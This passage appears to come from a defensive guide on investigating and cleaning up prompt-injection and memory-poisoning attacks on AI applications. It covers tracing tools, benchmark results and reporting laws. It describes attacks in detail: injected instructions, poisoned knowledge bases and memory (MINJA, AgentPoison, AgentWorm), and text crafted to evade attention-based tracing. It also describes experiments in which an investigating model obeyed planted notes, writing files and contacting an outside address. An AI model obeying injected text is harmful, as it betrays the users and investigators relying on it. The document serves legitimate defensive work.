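The AI tool's percentage share of the loss cannot be calculated, because each step in the attack depended on the one before. Muncaster reports no separate figure for the tool. According to Binance, the stolen token and the computer used on the day both came from machines that the attackers had reached through the tool, so the tool was involved in the entire $6.34 billion loss. But the attack also involved malware on the second engineer's computer, a powerful token on a laptop and unauthorised access to the service that signs transfers.

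It would be more useful to know whether the theft would have succeeded without the tool. The attackers already controlled one computer inside the company and might have reached the other two by ordinary means. A cybersecurity expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said that the company's own AI tools had become part of the hack. But the fake interview, the malware and the stolen token are familiar techniques, so the tool looks like one part of a mostly conventional attack.

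Neither Muncaster nor The Straits Times explains how the attackers used the tool to take over the machines. The attackers may have manipulated its model with malicious text, or used the access that the second engineer already had. If his login was enough, the compromise window for the tool starts in September, when the malware arrived, and 20 October is only the first known use. The potential exposure would then include everything he could reach through the tool over several weeks, whether or not it related to wallets.

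Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, and is keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers cannot use them. Its findings are still subject to independent review. Bulusu (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, that Binance had hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security procedures.

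## How do investigators find where the attack entered?

If the alarm company deletes the planted troubleshooting guide without finding out how it got into the document collection, another could get in the same way. An employee may have uploaded a supplier's file, or a program may have copied a web page that the attacker had edited. The entry point is where the malicious content first came into the application, which can happen days before the session that did the harm.

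Investigators look for the entry point by working backwards from the harm. They can follow the data through the application's code and logs, or examine the text the model read and estimate which part led to the bad output. Most of the tools for this are research prototypes from 2025 and 2026, and their developers tested them mainly on attacks they staged.

### The gap between the log and the code

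A trajectory log may show that an application consulted its knowledge base, but it usually leaves out the many function calls the program made to do so. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) illustrates this problem with GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches a question and writes a report.

In one example, a user complains that a report on Nvidia's share price contains false information. The model may have made it up, someone may have altered the web pages it read, or someone may have poisoned the knowledge base. The log lists the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model. From these, the analyst can rule out the first two explanations, but the log does not record which call loaded the bad file from the knowledge base.

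The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. The analyst can discard those on irrelevant paths by matching log messages to the lines of code that print them, but 1,518 remain. The attack entered through `loader.load()`, whose name doesn't indicate that it involves a knowledge base. To recognise it, the analyst has to find out what `loader` is, look up how it handles each type of file and read the function that contains the call. Checking every candidate this way would take hours.

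### How Origin narrows the search

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin that connects the steps in the log to the code.

1. Origin performs taint analysis, which means marking data from a possible source and following it through the program. It marks the result of every call to a library or outside service and records each variable the data could reach. In GPT-Researcher, this gives a graph of 7,284 variables.
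2. The developers label the functions that deal directly with an information source. The source is external if it is, for example, a user, a web page or the model, and internal if it is the application's own memory or knowledge base. They do this once, before any incident, and in GPT-Researcher only 41 of 607 functions needed a label.
3. Origin spreads these labels along the data paths and uses them to sort the functions into groups. One group receives input such as chat messages. Another fetches outside content or takes actions, a third reads and writes internal stores, and a fourth assembles prompts. Functions that do none of this go into a group for unknowns.
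4. It links each function to its variables. The result is a cross-layer graph, in which an analyst can ask about a step such as reading the knowledge base and get an answer in terms of code.
5. The analyst queries the graph, first by group and then by individual variable.

For the Nvidia report, the first query searches for data that flows from an internal store into a prompt, and from a prompt into an action. It returns 135 functions, but the analyst does not have to read them all. The damage appeared in a PDF, so the analyst filters for names containing "write" and quickly finds the function that produces PDFs. Eight of the functions belong to the group for internal stores, and three of those appear to load documents, one from a local disk, one from a cloud service and one from the program's working memory. The user kept the knowledge base on a local disk, so only the function that loads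 from there remains.

The second query searches for paths that data could take from that function to the PDF. Origin returns four, one of which matches the attack and starts at `loader.load()`. If the application logged the file name passed to this call, the analyst knows which file to remove. Otherwise, the analyst learns only where the developers should add logging.

### Eight incidents, and one large exclusion

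Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications and found the correct entry point every time. Five of the attacks took two queries each. The other three took four each, because the attacker's text had been stored and then retrieved in a later session.

In one of those three, a user of the chat assistant Quivr had unknowingly added a compromised website to a knowledge base. Days later, Quivr gave manipulated answers. With the first two queries, the analyst traced an answer to the knowledge base, and with the next two, to the call that had fetched the web page. If the analyst had stopped at the knowledge base, the user might have cleaned it and then imported the same page again.

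Three existing code analysis tools did much worse, even though Cai and colleagues gave them the correct entry point and asked them only to confirm it. The tools failed in 23 of 24 attempts, in some cases because they lost track of data that the application wrote to a database and read back later.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used the tool themselves and do not report how long an outside analyst would take. They tested four other people, but only on labelling functions. Origin also put some functions in the wrong group, with precision and recall between 70% and 88% depending on the application, so an analyst who looks only at the expected group could miss the right function.

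The larger limit is that Origin is meant for predefined workflows, in which the program's code determines the order of the steps. An agent such as OpenClaw runs in a loop where the model chooses each next tool, so investigators cannot tell from the code alone which tool brought in the malicious text. Origin can handle such a loop only if the attack enters and does its damage outside it. This was the case with SWE-agent, a coding agent that fetched a malicious GitHub issue before its loop began and applied the harmful change after it ended. Cline's issue-sorting agent would not meet this condition, because it would have run the attacker's install command inside the loop.

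### Agents that choose their own steps

For these agents, *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works from the log instead of the code. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. The download page contains a malicious instruction. While doing the job, the agent also registers the attacker's access key, reads the user's email, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own memory. An auditor notices only the cleared memory. Following the data would not connect all four actions, because some pass no data to one another. Legitimate actions are also mixed in between them.

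AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and goes back to the last user request before it. Many agents record their reasoning before each tool call, and AgentTracer uses these records to link the call to the text that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's request covers each call, allowing for unstated steps such as opening a file before sending it. It traces any call the request does not cover back to its source. If that source is outside content, such as the download page, AgentTracer reports an injection. Otherwise, the agent may have made a mistake.

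Yao and colleagues hid each attack among 9,000 harmless tool calls in five months of logs. AgentTracer found the exact log line where the malicious text entered for 94% of 600 attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it also reached 94%, while the best earlier method reached 76% and the coding agent Codex, reading the raw logs, reached 70%. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a general agent with a stronger model might come closer to AgentTracer's accuracy.

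AgentTracer needs logs that the attacker has not altered and a record of the agent's reasoning. A deployer that rents its model may not receive that record in full. When the researchers linked calls by chronological order instead of by the reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer also does not follow code that a tool call starts. At Cline, it could at best have connected the issue title to the install command. Investigators would have needed ordinary system logs to trace the attack from there to the build cache and the publishing credentials.

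### Which passage caused the output?

Even in a single session, a model may have read 50 documents, only one of which is malicious. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how much each passage contributed to an output.

Investigators can remove one passage and check whether the bad output becomes less likely, but this fails if the attacker planted five copies, because the other four still produce the output. They can also give the model each passage alone, which fails if two passages work only in combination. For example, one passage might say what Bob's favourite phrase is, while the other tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase.

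Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, address both problems with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Let v(R) be the probability that the model produces the bad output after reading only the set of passages R. Adding passage T raises this probability by v(R ∪ {T}) − v(R). The Shapley value of T is the average increase over all the orders in which the passages could be added. With 200 passages there are far too many orders to try, so TracLLM samples some of them and searches in groups:

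1. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it first divides them into eight groups of 25.
2. It scores each group by its effect on the output. It averages only the largest increases, such as the top fifth, because a passage that needs a partner has little effect until the partner is present.
3. It keeps the five best groups, splits each in half and scores the halves. It repeats this until every group contains one passage, which takes at most six rounds here.

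TracLLM still has to run the model many times. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, the numbers a language model computes to determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. It feeds the passages and the bad output through the model and records the attention weights from the output to each piece of each passage.

AttnTrace makes these weights more informative in two ways. Attention tends to concentrate on a few pieces of text, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Several malicious passages can also split the attention between them, which makes each look less important, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages. A passage's final score is its average across all 30 samples, counting zero for any sample that left it out.

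The table gives results from AttnTrace's evaluation, which used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. In the first test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In the second, they added five false texts per question to a knowledge base of 2.7 million texts, and the model received the 50 most relevant. Each method could flag five passages.

| Method | Malicious passages found, injected instructions | Time | Malicious passages found, poisoned knowledge base | Time |
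|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 13% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 17% | 2 s | 74% | 1 s |
| Test each passage alone | 77% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |
| AttnTrace | 81% | 22 s | 96% | 9 s |

The scores in the first test look low because some instructions ran across two passages. There were about six malicious passages on average, so even a perfect method that named five would have found only about 82% of them.

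Testing each passage alone found the injected instructions as well as TracLLM did, in about a hundredth of the time. The extra computation is worthwhile mainly when passages work together. In a test with two such passages, TracLLM found 98% of the injected instructions and 91% of the false texts, while AttnTrace found 98% of the instructions and 99% of the false texts.

Both methods can help a deployer that rents its model. TracLLM can compare the wording of outputs if the provider does not reveal probabilities. AttnTrace needs the model's internal weights, but it can use an open model as a stand-in. With Llama-3.1-8B standing in for GPT-5, it found 92% of the passages containing injected instructions, compared with 93% when Llama had generated the output. A stand-in might do worse on an attack that affects only the original model.

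### Attackers who know about the tracing

An attacker who expects an investigation could try to write text that controls the output but receives low attention weights. The AttnTrace paper tested this with an optimisation program that searched for a prefix or suffix to the malicious text that would achieve both. The attacks succeeded in 94% of cases with a prefix and 98% with a suffix, and AttnTrace identified the malicious text in every successful one. The program could not lower the weights to the level of ordinary text without losing the attacker's answer.

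This result is strong, but the test was narrow. It used one small model and placed a single malicious text at the end of the input. Splitting the instruction into four pieces and scattering them worked better for the attacker. When AttnTrace flagged five passages, it found between 77% and 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. Flagging ten raised that to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of those passages were not part of the attack, which is acceptable if a person will read all ten.

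TracLLM is mathematically guaranteed to find the passages responsible for an output if it is allowed to name enough of them. The proof assumes either that the output appears only when all of these passages are present, or that it appears whenever at least one is. An attack may meet neither assumption, for example if any two of three planted texts are enough to produce the output.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to mark the injected words themselves. It splits the input into coherent segments, identifies those containing injected instructions, and then looks for data the attacker supplied with them. The paper reports accurate results against eight existing attacks and eight that the researchers adapted to evade the method. However, when AttnTrace's developers ran PromptLocate on long documents, about 93% of the text it marked was harmless. One of them had also helped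 develop PromptLocate, so the test is unlikely to have been biased against it. They suspect the errors come from PromptLocate's detector, which had not been trained on long texts.

Narrowing the input first may help detectors avoid flagging clean documents. A related detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long document as malicious, including the clean ones. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents but missed up to 21% of the attacks.

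### From one answer to the whole collection

These methods examine only what the model read in one session. If an attacker planted 20 false documents and the application retrieved five, removing those five leaves 15 in the collection, and the next search may return five of them.

RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), therefore repeats the search. It retrieves the documents most relevant to the user's question, identifies those responsible for the wrong answer and retrieves again without them. It stops when none of the top results is poisoned. This takes much less work than checking the whole collection, but it may miss poisoned documents that affect only questions the investigators don't ask.

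RAGForensics also judges each document separately. AttnTrace's developers report that RAGForensics does about as well as AttnTrace on ordinary attacks but poorly when the malicious instruction is split between documents. The same is true of RAGOrigin, another tool for tracing poisoned documents.

A newer method, CodeTracer, traces bad suggestions from a coding assistant to poisoned training files. In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), it still worked when attackers knew how it operated, while the methods it was compared with failed completely. But an attacker can mislead it by submitting false reports of bad suggestions, and the same trick could affect any investigation that starts from a complaint. Before tracing a reported answer, the team should check its own logs to confirm that the application gave that answer.

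### AI agents as investigators

AI agents are an obvious choice for reading thousands of log entries. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they investigate computers after an attack. The test uses ten cloud servers that the researchers compromised through weak settings, software flaws and, in one case, a malicious npm package. None of the attacks involves manipulating an AI application, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well agents can trace a prompt injection.

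Each agent received a copy of a server's disk and a security product's alerts and scan results. It had to reconstruct the attack, assess the server's weaknesses and write a plan to fix them. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints covering 52 capability items, such as finding a particular kind of hidden access. Three language models graded the reports.

The best of the 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found every problem and planned every repair on even one server. The agents were good at following up alerts but often missed intrusions that had not triggered any. On average, they scored 75.4% on detecting the intrusion but 58.8% on detecting the mechanisms that would let the attacker return. All the models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, with a gap of 34.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Their repair plans tended to include the obvious first fix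 and leave out the rest.

Newer models may do better, but the pattern still matters for AI applications because a false note in memory can restart an attack. An investigating agent should have a list of every place to check, including memory, stored instructions and document collections, so that it does not stop at whatever set off the alarm.

### Malicious text in the evidence

An agent that investigates a prompt injection has to read text that has already manipulated one model. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) showed that such text can also affect the investigation. They planted notes on disk images and had Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, examine the images with standard forensic software.

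One note led the model to change its answer about what two photographs showed. Another led it to write a file to the investigator's computer, and a third led it to contact an outside address, which could warn a suspect. In the third case, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the note was an attack, but the model followed it anyway. Each demonstration was run only once, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. The second and third attacks also required the investigator to have given the model permission to write files or use the network.

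A person who reviews the model's findings may not notice the manipulation, because a file can contain text that the model reads but the person can't see, such as white text on a white background. Breitinger and colleagues also point to automation bias, the tendency to check a computer's results less carefully than one's own.

Tracing methods differ in how easily the malicious text can mislead them. Asking a model to cite its sources is the riskiest, since the malicious text can include an instruction to cite something else. AgentTracer uses a language model to interpret the log, and its published tests do not include text written to mislead that model. AttnTrace also runs the malicious text through a model but uses the attention weights instead of the answer, so an instruction to blame another document is not enough to mislead it. Origin analyses the application's code without needing to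 process the malicious text.

At the alarm company, an investigating agent could work on a copy of the logs, without network access or credentials, and be allowed to write only its report. If it concludes that the guide came from a supplier's web page, it should cite the log entry for the download. An employee can then open that entry as plain text, which makes any white type visible, and check the address and time against the firewall's own record.

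## Who has to act, and who has to be told?

The alarm company can use its own logs to trace the planted guide, and can delete it without asking anyone. But it needs the model's provider to retrain the model that followed the guide's instructions, and to find out whether the same text has worked on other companies' assistants. It may also have to inform a regulator and its customers before the investigation is over.

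### What each side can see and change

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the servers it runs on and standard filters. Companies that use the model are responsible for the prompts, the application's own filters and noticing incidents. These responsibilities mostly concern prevention. During a response, it matters more who can do each job, which depends on whether a company built its application on a rented model or bought a finished assistant such as Copilot.

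| Task | Built on a rented model | Bought as a finished service |
|---|---|---|
| Read prompts, outputs and tool calls | Deployer, from its own logs | Customer, as far as the vendor's tools allow |
| Check the model service's own logs | Provider | Vendor |
| Change the system prompt, tools or memory | Deployer | Vendor, apart from the settings it offers |
| Revoke access to mail, files and payments | Deployer | Customer |
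| Repair the code around the model | Deployer | Vendor |
| Retrain or withdraw the model | Provider | Vendor or its model supplier |
| Look for the same attack elsewhere | Provider | Vendor |

Customers can still cut off access in both cases. Only Microsoft could repair the filters that EchoLeak got past, but a customer's administrator can block Copilot from confidential folders.

Often another company sits between the model provider and the customer, such as a software firm that builds a mail assistant on a rented model and sells it. Its customers call the firm, which then calls the provider. The most useful terms in their contracts are probably a security contact who answers at night, a minimum time for keeping logs, and a deadline in hours for reporting a breach to the customer.

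### While the provider investigates

The deployer should first ask the provider to preserve its logs, which the provider may otherwise delete within weeks. The deployer should also send the exact malicious text, the time and time zone, the model version, what the model did, and the identifiers the provider's service attached to each request. The provider can then find the right records and search for the same text in other customers' traffic, as far as its privacy terms allow.

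The deployer can protect itself without waiting to learn why the model followed the instructions in the text. It can leave the affected tool switched off, save replies as drafts instead of sending them, reduce the permissions on the assistant's token or move to another model.

The deployer should also ask whether the provider has changed the model or its filters since the attack. Otherwise, if the attack fails in a test, the deployer may credit its own new filter when the attack was stopped by a change that the provider could later reverse.

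### Five reporting laws

The table covers four EU laws and one US law. Their deadlines run in parallel, so one attack on a bank's AI assistant can trigger several.

| Law | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (personal data) | The organisation that decides how the data is used | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Finding a likely causal link between the system and a serious incident | Immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware (10 for a death, 2 for the widest harms) |
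| NIS2 (essential services) | Energy, health, digital and other listed organisations | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| DORA (finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally at most 24 after becoming aware |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Organisations that the final rule will define | Reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom; not yet in force |

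The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, treats an organisation as aware under the GDPR once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In the payroll example, the organisation became aware at 15:20, when the analyst read the full text, not at 14:10, when the alert came in. The 72 hours include nights and weekends. A provider that handles data on a deployer's behalf must tell the deployer "without undue delay". The GDPR gives no figure in hours for this, so the contract should set one.

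Under DORA, a bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an attack as major and within 24 hours of learning of it. If it learns of an attack at 14:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 18:00, the report is due at 22:00. If it classifies the attack at 13:00 on Tuesday, the report is due an hour later. A bank that needs more than 24 hours to classify an attack has four hours from that decision. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

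*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the AI Act's reporting deadlines, including a two-day limit for widespread infringements of EU law and for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Other serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for the authorities.

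A company can be a "provider" under the Act without realising it. The term includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, so an online shop that builds its own refund agent is the agent's provider, even though it rents the model.

However, hardly anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules that define those. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change Article 73, so the duty probably exists but covers almost no systems until the definitions apply. An ordinary mail assistant or refund agent will probably not be high-risk even then. Some providers, including those that build a high-risk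 system on their own general-purpose model, will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause, unless it has told the authorities first. The rule concerns investigation, so switching off a tool to stop ongoing harm should be allowed. Resetting the system's memory to see whether the fault disappears would be riskier.

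The EU may relax some of these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's notification deadline to 96 hours and limiting notification to high-risk breaches. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. No obligation has changed so far, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted in November.

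Statute sets CIRCIA's deadlines, but Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) explains that its scope depends on a rule from CISA. On 10 November, Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still under White House review, more than a year after the legal deadline for finishing it. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other US organisations still have duties under state breach notification laws, which exist in all 50 states.

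### A successful injection with no proven loss

In the payroll attack, the assistant copied salary figures into its memory but sent nothing out. Suppose the company is in the EU and its logs are complete.

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access, so a breach can occur even if the data never leaves the company. Here, the salaries ended up in the notes of a clerk who wasn't authorised to see them. If she never saw them and the company removes the note, the risk to employees is low. The company then probably doesn't have to notify the authority, but it must keep an internal record of the breach and its effects.

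Now suppose that 20 minutes of the mail log are missing, starting at 13:52. There is still no proof that the salaries leaked. But the GDPR exempts a breach from notification only if it is unlikely to put people at risk, and the company can no longer show that. It should notify within 72 hours, explain the gap and send more details later, which the GDPR allows. The Data Protection Board says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

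The other laws depend less on personal data. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it has caused severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, or is capable of doing so. Salary figures in a clerk's notes would not qualify, but an injection that gave an outsider control of a water company's pumps could, even if the company stopped it before it caused harm.

DORA has the lowest threshold of the five for a case like this. Under its classification rules, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data loss. A bank therefore does not need proof of loss to classify an incident as major.

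It is less clear whether a prompt injection counts as unauthorised access, because the attacker never logs in and the assistant uses its own valid credential. CoSAI treats attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or availability as breaches even when they are indirect, but this is an industry group's view, not a legal ruling. Still, an outsider who gets an assistant to open a file has used access that nobody gave them, so a bank would be unwise to stay silent on the grounds that the access was authorised.

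CIRCIA would probably not cover the payroll attack. The statute excludes incidents that only threaten to cause harm, and CISA's 2024 proposal generally requires a substantial loss or disruption. The exception is unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or supplier, which would count however little harm it caused. The final rule may be narrower, because companies objected that the proposed definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

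The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, but the concern applies to small deployers too, because tracing an injection can take longer than three days. Reporting in stages addresses much of this concern. For example, Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and NIS2 requires little in the first 24 hours. Teams should state in that first report which facts are missing.

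### Which customers to tell

The GDPR also requires an organisation to tell the affected people if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. At the alarm company, the attacker received 220 customers' records and perhaps up to 40 more from the sessions without logs. Burglars could use these records, so the company should contact those 220 customers directly.

Because three hours of logs are missing, the company knows only that the other 40 are among 60,000 customers. The GDPR allows a public announcement where contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, but emailing all 60,000 would take little effort because the company already has their addresses. The message should explain that at most 40 of them are affected and what to do, such as changing the alarm code. Many people will worry needlessly.

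### When a vendor repairs a flaw silently

A vendor can repair a hosted service without any customer noticing. Since June 2024, Microsoft has issued CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. It issued one for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) but not for the gap in Copilot's audit log.

There are reasonable arguments for staying silent. Customers have no fix to install, they learn to ignore notices that come too often, and a detailed description helps people attack similar products. That last risk is greater for prompt injection than for most bugs, because text that worked on one assistant may work on another with few changes.

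If an attacker could have used a flaw before the vendor repaired it, customers need to search their logs and may have reporting duties of their own. Disclosure also lets other vendors check for the same mistake. These reasons to disclose are stronger when the flaw could have exposed data or left records incomplete. In those cases the vendor should tell customers at least the dates and the kind of data involved, but can withhold the text of the working attack until other vendors have had time to repair their products.

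A CVE number is useful for this but not essential. It suits specific faults like EchoLeak's better than a model's general tendency to follow malicious text, because the vendor may not have fixed that tendency in any version.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software that customers install to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and inform affected users. The Act mostly does not cover services that run entirely in the cloud.

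Deployers also need someone to read reports from researchers, as Cline's unanswered emails show. Researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days before publishing. That is far too long to leave an exploitable agent running, so the deployer should disable the affected tool first, then use the time to repair it properly. If the flaw lies partly in the model, the deployer should pass the report on to the provider, with the researcher's agreement.

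### Sharing with other defenders

Attackers can easily reword an injection, so its exact wording will be useful to other defenders for less time than a description of how it arrived, which tools the agent then called, where the agent tried to send data and what stopped it. CoSAI recommends removing personal data first and sharing the information in STIX, a standard format that security tools can read automatically. It adds that the work of anonymising data often discourages companies from sharing at all.

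A company can get warnings about current attacks from its sector's information sharing centre or from CISA. Mascellino reports that CISA's new form, released on 9 November, includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so the free-text description matters. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure. A US law from 2015 also shields companies from some legal risks of sharing. CyberEyeQ Newsletter lists the law's expiry date as 11 December 2026, so companies should check whether Congress has renewed it.

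MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies that companies can contribute. Responders can use it to describe an attack in terms others will recognise and to look up related methods. It does not show how common each method is, and its case studies mix real attacks with researchers' demonstrations.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from the public, many of them based on news articles. It is good for finding precedents, but it omits attacks that companies keep quiet, and an entry can be no more certain than the articles behind it. The number of entries therefore reflects publicity more than the number of attacks.

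The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a confidential channel for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. Ordinary deployers have no direct access to it and depend on their providers to pass on warnings. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, so telling it about an attack does not satisfy any of the five laws. It wants governments to design sharing schemes so that voluntary tips don't accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would share less if they did.

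The alarm company could warn others by sending its sector's centre a short description of the guide and the addresses of the supplier's page and the attacker's site. If the company includes the malicious text, it should send that text as an encoded file with a clear warning, because recipients may have AI assistants that read their mail.

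## How are poisoned data and unwanted actions cleaned up before service resumes?

The alarm company can delete the planted troubleshooting guide in seconds, but its search index may still contain the guide's text, and 31 customers have received the false support number. Before the assistant returns to normal work, the team has to remove the malicious content from every source the model could read it from again, and repair what the assistant did in other systems.

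### Where an attack can persist

Matsuoka lists ways to reset most parts of an agent. The table adapts that list and adds caches and scheduled tasks.

| Place | What an attack may leave there | What to compare it with | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | False notes, including ones the agent wrote itself | An export from before the attack | Delete the notes or restore the export |
| Summaries | The false claim in new words | The original messages or documents | Delete, then write new ones from clean originals |
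| Document index | Passages from deleted files | The list of approved documents | Rebuild from approved documents |
| Caches | Saved answers and web pages | Nothing | Empty |
| Tool descriptions | Hidden instructions to the model | The version a person approved | Restore that version and block unreviewed changes |
| Plugins | Malicious code or instructions | The publisher's signed package | Remove and reinstall |
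| Startup prompts and settings | A command that runs in every session | A signed copy that the agent cannot edit | Restore the copy |
| Scheduled tasks | A job that runs later | A list of jobs and their owners | Cancel any job that nobody can explain |
| Fine-tuned weights | Behaviour learned from poisoned examples | The hash of an earlier version | Return to that version |

A trusted copy must date from before the attack, and the agent must have been unable to change it. Matsuoka recommends keeping backups under accounts that ordinary agents cannot use, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Comparing hashes shows whether plugins, prompts or weights have changed. Memory changes every day, so a difference from the backup is weak evidence of tampering, and responders have to find out where the new entries came from.

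Missing one infected location can undo the rest of the cleanup. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware wrote its command into the settings of both a code editor and a coding agent, then searched the disk for other projects to infect. A developer who cleaned only one project could have restarted the malware by opening another.

An agent that behaves normally may still carry malicious text. Matsuoka describes tests of AgentWorm, an experimental attack that spreads between agents through messages. Text in an agent's startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials. A filter could block the harmful command while the agent continued to pass the text to others. Agents that share memory or settings therefore need cleaning together, with synchronisation switched off until all are clean.

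Deployers that rent a model without fine-tuning it can skip the last row of the table. For other deployers, more training does not reliably remove a hidden behaviour. In one experiment that Matsuoka reviews, attacks generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data.

### CoSAI's playbooks for poisoned memory

One CoSAI playbook covers MINJA, a memory injection attack that requires only ordinary use of the agent. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to store false reasoning about, for example, a patient. When a doctor later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the false record as an example to follow.

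The response team first suspends access to the affected part of the agent's memory and isolates the session. Analysts compare the suspicious records with earlier, harmless ones. They delete or relabel the bad records, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack affected its planning. To find the bad records, the team needs to know whose questions prompted each one, because the agent wrote them itself and an author field would name only the agent.

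In AgentPoison, the attacker plants malicious records in an agent's memory or document collection, and the agent retrieves them when a request contains certain trigger words. According to Matsuoka, such attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although fewer than 0.1% of the records were malicious and normal performance fell by less than 1%. Ordinary test questions would therefore probably not reveal malicious records that a cleanup had missed. In CoSAI's playbook, the team quarantines suspicious records and a person reviews them. The team then purges the bad ones, updates the index and resets the agent if necessary.

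Both playbooks end with logging the incident. Neither includes a step for finding notes the agent derived from a poisoned record, or for undoing actions the agent took because of one. CoSAI's general advice on eradication recommends trying to reproduce the attack, and a team should add that step to both playbooks.

### Why deleting the original is not enough

To make a document searchable, an application usually splits it into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It typically stores the embeddings and the text in an index. Deleting the original file leaves its passages in the index until a program updates it. CoSAI's playbook for poisoned tags in a document collection therefore includes computing new embeddings for the approved items and rebuilding the index.

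Summaries are harder to clean because they may share few words with the original. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the expiry date, so on 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account. Deleting the PDF would not remove those details from the agent's memory.

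Chen and colleagues tested how well agents can repair their own memory, using 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent came across malicious content during an ordinary task. If it stored the content, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory. They used one to test whether a later task would cause harm. With the other, they asked the agent to correct its memory without telling it which entry was malicious.

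The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of all runs and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. When the memory was poisoned, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content without losing any required memories in 56.1% of cases. Results differed by up to 41.3 percentage points between the agent's built-in memory and other memory systems. A team that already knows which entry is malicious can delete it directly and will probably do better than the agents, but it should still inspect the memory store afterwards, as the researchers did.

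### Removing what grew from a bad entry

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that is used after investigators have identified the faulty entries in an agent's memory. The program uses the agent's logs to trace each entry to the claims, plans, tool calls and later memories that depended on it. It keeps any of these that also has support from an unaffected source, such as a separate tool result. It deletes the faulty entries, takes unsupported memories out of use and reruns only the steps needed for a new answer.

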